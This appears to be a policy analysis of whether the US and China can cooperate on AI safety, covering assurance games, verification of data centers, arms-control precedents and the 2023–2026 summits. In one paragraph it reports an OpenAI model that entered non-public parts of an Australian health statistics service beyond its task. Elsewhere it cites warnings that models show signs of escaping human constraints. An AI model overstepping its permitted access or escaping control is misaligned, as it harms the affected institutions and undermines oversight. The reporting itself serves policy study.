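Hidden progress matters most at those intermediate levels, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one that races, six months of undetected racing produces a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Restraint then holds only if firms can detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

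### An assurance game

A simpler game shows why expectations matter. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain, but a state that expects the other to race should race too. Economists call this an assurance game, because each side needs to be assured of the other's restraint. If p is the probability that the other state restrains, the expected payoffs are:

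restraining = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

racing = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice for a government only if the chance that the other side will also show restraint is at least 2/3. A government that puts that chance at 60% would race, because racing has an expected value of 2.6, compared with 2.4 for restraint, even though it would prefer that both sides show restraint.

Verification can lower this threshold. If inspectors catch cheating early, a state that restrained alone can restart before it falls far behind. Suppose this raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 1 + 3p, and the threshold falls to 1/2, so 60% confidence is enough. If early detection also cut the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, the threshold would fall to 1/3. Hostility between blocs can raise the threshold. If a state feared domination so much that restraining alone was worth −2,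 it would need to be 80% confident that the other side would restrain too.

The game's numbers are invented, and it leaves out a lot. Its two equal states choose once between all-out racing and restraint, whereas real governments can adjust their policies month by month and private companies do most of the development. The game also assumes that inspections cost nothing and never raise a false alarm, though a false alarm could itself start a race.

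Researchers disagree most about whether racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the table, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the US-Chinese contest as a trust dilemma, another name for this kind of game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side values its relative power above safety. If the payoff for racing alone were 5, a state would do better by racing whatever the other did, even if the payoff for restraining alone rose to 1. But the formula behind the paper's argument counts only the two sides' capabilities and has no term for a disaster that would hurt both, so the argument assumes much of its conclusion.

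In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found that rival states may race or pause, depending on how much they fear catastrophe, how far one leads the other and how much the winner gains. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. When they fear it less, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, either the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the laggard races for a chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier when the winner gains less.

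Holding a rival back may widen a bloc's lead and so make it safer for that bloc to pause, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that whoever falls behind is more likely to cut corners. In that study's game, leaving aside the risk of losing everything, two players who always ignore safety can expect 68 points each, compared with 59 each for two careful players. Mutual caution gives a higher expected score only once that risk exceeds about 13%.

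### Fewer parties and more leverage

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that a pause between the two leading AI powers would involve few players and a large shared stake, both of which make cooperation between rivals easier. A deal between them would also cover most of the computing power behind the most capable AI, even if no other country belonged to a bloc.

Blocs would matter more in third countries. A limit on training in the United States and China would achieve little if companies could move the work to Malaysia or the Persian Gulf. A bloc's leader could require partners that depended on its chips to adopt the same limit, much as Washington obtained security commitments from the UAE. But the leader has less leverage when its partners hedge by keeping ties to both blocs. Many WAICO members use American chips and cloud services, so China has little power to enforce a limit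 there, and several Pax Silica members already disagree with Washington about mandatory testing.

Control of the chip supply provides leverage and a way to verify compliance. A supplier can sell more to a country that accepts inspections and less to one that refuses. Its sales records also show roughly how much computing power a buyer has to account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used in training and track chips to check compliance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to restrict trade in order to obtain limits on both sides.

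As China makes more of its own chips, the United States has less leverage to negotiate a safety agreement and less ability to verify one. A threat to stop sales has little force if China can do without American chips, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not even want the chips on offer. American sales records also leave out chips made in Chinese factories, and to count those, inspectors would need production records that only Beijing could make available. Since export controls encourage China to replace American chips, the United States may have more to offer in exchange for inspections now than it will later.

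### Cold War precedents

The Cold War divided countries into blocs far more completely than AI does today, yet the leaders of those blocs still reached agreements on dangerous technology. How well the agreements worked depended heavily on what each side could observe about the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teletype hotline in 1963, after messages between their capitals had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hotline limited no weapons, so neither side had to verify compliance. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary ways to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, as ABC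 News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports, is another. But a government may not know that a company's model has escaped, or whose model is attacking its networks, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required American and Soviet warships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see the other ship's violations. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States and China later created their own maritime safety talks, and IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting the format of those talks for AI. AI incidents may be harder for the other country to detect, because the developer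 may have the only records.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for bloc leaders getting their partners to join an agreement. Washington and Moscow worked out much of the text together because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Their allies joined, though Japan didn't ratify until 1976. The treaty promised help with civilian nuclear energy to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests sharing the benefits of safe AI in a similar way.

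Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material declared by states without nuclear weapons. They missed a secret Iraqi program, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s.

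The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their own arsenals, but limits on American and Chinese AI would require inspections of both countries, which is closer to the US-Soviet missile treaties. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Nuclear arms control is now weak. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference also ended that year without consensus.

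The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret biological weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect defense and commercial secrets.

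An AI agreement would be hard to verify for some of the same reasons as a biological weapons agreement, since civilian and military work can look alike and inspections could expose secrets. But inspectors have a better chance of finding a data center for training leading models, which is large and uses a great deal of electricity, than a biological weapons laboratory, which can fit in an ordinary building. Once training ends, though, anyone with access to the model can copy it, which is not true of a missile.

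### Checking a rival's data centers

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expect much less progress on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and hold military secrets. So that states need not rely on a rival's AI chips, they suggest putting separate monitoring devices in a data center's networking equipment. The devices could use older chip technology, which both sides could inspect or manufacture together.

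Monitoring devices in each country's data centers would record cryptographic commitments, short codes that can be used to check the data later without revealing it now. The operator would then submit the data to a neutral data center that both sides had built and secured. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, run the agreed tests and report only the results. The United States and China could therefore use different AI chips and still check each other, if both allowed inspectors and monitoring devices into their data centers.

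Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. The technical layers are security features on chips, taps on the data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these layers until substantial further research is done. States could start using whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work sooner, but the value of these human sources depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep the secret.

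Secret data centers are a separate weakness. The system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* monitors a known data center's connection to the outside world, but the paper does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

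Rivals may be able to do some of the remaining research together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects. Chinese and Western scholars have already written one paper on verification together, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn broad safety goals into claims that each side can check. The Carnegie Endowment proposes a more limited approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which countries strengthen their own safety work and exchange selected information about threats and testing.

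Even good verification might support a pause for only a limited time. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the second-place country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret development to catch a paused leader. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the second-place country would need only 5.7 months. Cooperation is no longer worthwhile once catching up takes less than about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

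These dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But they show another way China's chip production matters. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

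## What have rival states managed to agree on AI safety?

The United States and China have endorsed several of the same international statements on AI since 2023 and have made a few promises to each other. The most specific promise, made in November 2024, is to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The most practical is a September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither country has accepted limits on the models it may train or the inspections that such limits would require.

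### Bletchley, Geneva and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop policies to manage them, but set no tests, thresholds or deadlines. On the second day, the United States, nine of its allies and partners and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models for severe risks.

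The summit also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. The report summarizes the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US restrictions on AI technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office, although neither government announced it had suspended the talks.

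At the Seoul summit a week later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon. China took part but did not sign. The signatories hoped to make progress on the thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but the final statement from Paris did not include any thresholds.

Companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, pledged in Seoul to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In March 2025, the independent evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese.

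### The statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting of Biden's presidency, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for a prudent approach to military AI. The United States, Britain and France had made the nuclear commitment in 2022, but China had not.

Both governments published the promise in their own accounts of the meeting, so either could later quote the other's words back to it. They did not agree on a way to verify it. An inspector would have to examine the command systems that nuclear states guard most closely, and even then could not easily tell whether an officer was making a real decision or approving whatever the software recommended. The promise was also easy to make, because neither government wanted to let a machine control its nuclear weapons.

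### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the EU.

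In the network's first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model to see whether they would get comparable results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. This work matters for any future agreement because a shared limit would be of little use if two laboratories measured the same model and got different results.

China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several Chinese research institutions. The split resembles a division into blocs, although Kenya belongs to the network and has also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed. The network members' priorities have changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the US institute dropped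 "safety" from its name that June, and the network dropped the word from its own name in December.

### Paris, New Delhi and the military AI summits

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and put more emphasis on investment and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

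In February 2026 the United States, China and Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organizations. The declaration is voluntary and deals mainly with wider access to AI and its economic benefits. On safety, it supports a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The US delegation had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so its endorsement shows how few commitments the declaration contains.

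A separate series of summits deals with AI in war. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a more detailed text. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

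### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a non-binding Chinese one that July on helping poorer countries use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, even though Washington was tightening its chip controls at the time.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect companies or recommend particular policies. Both the panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian uses of AI. The resolution passed without a vote, but the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only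 Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. China and many of America's European allies voted in favor.

### The September 2026 agreement

AI returned to the US–China agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with moving the two governments toward a more pragmatic discussion. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The discussion was part of wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

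Trump lowered expectations on September 24, the day Xi came to the White House. He said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same view (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi urged safeguards at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

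Two days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts them seventh of eight. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

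The two texts are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "SI incidents". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This probably makes little difference, since Trump adopted "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", which he thinks sounds fake. But if an official took the term literally, an accident involving an ordinary model would fall outside the agreement.

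Officials differed more in how they described the dialogue's purpose. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent was more specific in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither of these aims is on the Chinese list. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development.

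### Whether the incident channel works

An alert system needs someone on duty at each end, a rule for what to report and an understanding of what happens next. By November 17, the governments had published none of these details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The system's status was also unclear. A week after both governments announced the agreement, Brown's (2026) article was still headlined *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, and in November Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish the system. The governments may have set it up privately in some form, but no public record shows that either side has sent an alert or tested it.

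The missing rule on what to report is the hardest part. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is hard to say whether Washington should have reported this to Beijing. The model had gone beyond its intended task, which might interest any government, but it had not touched a Chinese system. A bilateral channel also would not have helped Australia.

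According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Governments may also refuse to talk during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had the means to talk. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but expects distrust to make even that difficult.

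### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump then told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but said they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

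Bessent described a second agreement the next day. He gave two versions of it in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"; in the other, they should be involved before the launch of any "major military operation". Only the first would cover a ship's defenses that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The second might still allow drones to choose their own targets once a commander had started the operation. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

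Neither agreement appears in the Chinese account of the meeting, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The account reports Xi's view that the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump's call for cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. The table compares the two sides' accounts of the autumn's talks.

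| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Absent from the September list |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Favored by both leaders, according to Trump | Absent from the November account |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed by both leaders, according to Bessent | Only Xi's general call for human control |

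Official accounts of such meetings are selective, so China's silence does not show that Xi rejected the two points. But both governments' accounts included the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, while the wider military promise of 2026 comes from an American official's television interview. China could later say that it never agreed to it. The September texts also included a promise of another exchange on AI in November. The governments had announced no separate date for it by November 17, and the leaders' meeting may have been the only exchange that took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

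Trump also rejected global rules at the Shenzhen summit, telling leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. The two positions are compatible with an alert channel, which imposes no regulation, but leave little room for a treaty.

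### Appeals for a wider agreement

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share alerts under a text that their own government has not joined.

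On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That would be very fast. After the first call for a scientific panel, the UN took about 11 months to pass a resolution creating it and another six to appoint its members, even though the panel has no power over anyone.

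Concern about AI risk seems to be growing among Chinese officials. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (LessWrong, November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The essay does not commit China to a negotiating position, and warnings about AI also support China's case for international bodies like the one it hosts in Shanghai. Still, officials look to party journals for what they can safely say, and those who want serious talks can now cite this essay.

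### Chip controls beside the dates of talks

If technology blocs obstruct coordination on AI safety, talks should stall when Washington tightens its chip controls. The table lists the main times it tightened them, alongside the talks closest in date.

| US step | Nearest talks | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2023: broader chip rules | Bletchley, November 1, 2023 | 15 days | China attended and signed |
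| May 7, 2024: some licenses to supply Huawei revoked | Geneva, May 14, 2024 | 7 days | Talks went ahead, with no second round |
| December 2, 2024: new limits on memory and chipmaking tools | Lima, November 16, 2024 | 16 days (talks first) | Nuclear promise already made |
| September 29, 2025: rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Busan, October 30, 2025 | 31 days | Trade truce, and the US suspended the rule |
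| May 31, 2026: license rule for Chinese subsidiaries abroad confirmed | Beijing, May 13–15, 2026 | 16 days (talks first) | AI talks resumed in September |
| November 16, 2026: limits on remote access | Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | 3 days | Meeting went ahead |

None of these steps led either government to cancel or publicly suspend AI talks, though the first broad controls, of October 2022, came before any such talks had begun. The only postponement in the leaders' recent schedule was of Trump's visit to Beijing, which moved from April to May 2026 because of the Iran war, according to *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. The visit went ahead even though the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports.

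China sometimes suspends talks in protest. It broke off military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. It has evidently not treated chip controls as the same kind of offense.

Washington moved to loosen several export controls in the second half of 2025, including those on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, but Washington and Beijing are not known to have held official AI safety talks that year. The Busan meeting produced a trade deal, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises on rare earths and on retaliation against American chipmakers. The Geneva talks and the nuclear promise came under Biden, while the controls were getting tighter.

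This is weak evidence that controls are harmless. There are only six cases, and Washington acts on chips so often that almost any meeting will fall within a few weeks of some new measure. The recent AI talks have also been attached to meetings about trade. If China had stayed away to protest the November rule, it would have given up a discussion of tariffs, farm purchases and the truce that lasts until January 10, 2027. A separate AI negotiation might have been easier to cancel.

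The governments may also time their talks and export controls around each other. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that no new export controls accompanied the May summit, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) lists preventing such controls among Beijing's aims there. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Washington was holding back some controls to protect trade talks. So talks can delay controls, and the prospect of controls can give China a reason to talk. Comparing dates is not enough to separate these effects from the one in question.

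Controls could also weaken talks that went ahead, by making both sides offer less. In Geneva, Chinese officials spent part of the only session complaining about them. In September 2026, the negotiators left controls out and reached an agreement within a week, but it required neither side to reveal or give up anything of value. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy.

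### Domestic politics and disagreement over the risks

The record since 2023 does not seem to fit the steady pattern that rivalry between camps should produce, in which each power rejects texts that the other favors and its partners do the same.

| Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI (February 2023) | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley (November 2023) | Yes | Yes |
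| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Yes | No |
| Seoul, military AI (September 2024) | Yes | No |
| Safety institute network (November 2024) | Yes | No |
| Paris summit (February 2025) | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, military AI (February 2026) | No | No |
| UN panel members (February 2026) | No | Yes |
| New Delhi (February 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Call for mandatory testing (September 2026) | No | No |
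| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | No |

The texts that the United States supported without China all date from 2024, and those that China supported without the United States all date from 2025 or later. The change coincides with Trump's return to office in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day. American allies mostly did not follow him. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign in Paris, but France, Germany and Japan signed. The change of government in the United States explains this better than two hardening blocs do. Bloc politics better explains 2024, when China stayed out of three initiatives shaped by the United States and its partners.

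Domestic politics may also explain Trump's move from leaving AI "exactly where it is" in September to minimum guardrails in November, since the Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections between the two meetings. But the timing is the only evidence for a link, and the guardrails are so vague that his position may have changed very little.

Disagreement over the risks is another possible obstacle. Bessent said in June 2026 that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). After Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees the other side's progress as the main danger will want alerts and crisis lines, but has little reason to slow down. This explanation overlaps with rivalry, though, because China getting ahead is a risk only if the two countries are opponents. Fear of losing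 ground may even have helped to start the talks. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claimed that Washington wanted the September summit because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

Agreements among friendly countries are a better test of whether division into blocs is the main obstacle to agreement. If it were, the members of each bloc should have gone much further with each other than the United States and China have. The EU has done so by passing binding rules for its members, but elsewhere the difference is small. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed, is a treaty, but it concerns human rights and democracy and sets no limits on advanced models. The safety institutes share tests but cannot stop a release. Only six countries signed the Paris Call,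 and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has published a common limit on dangerous AI. Governments that trust each other have also been unwilling to restrain their developers, so rivalry between Washington and Beijing cannot fully explain the lack of limits.
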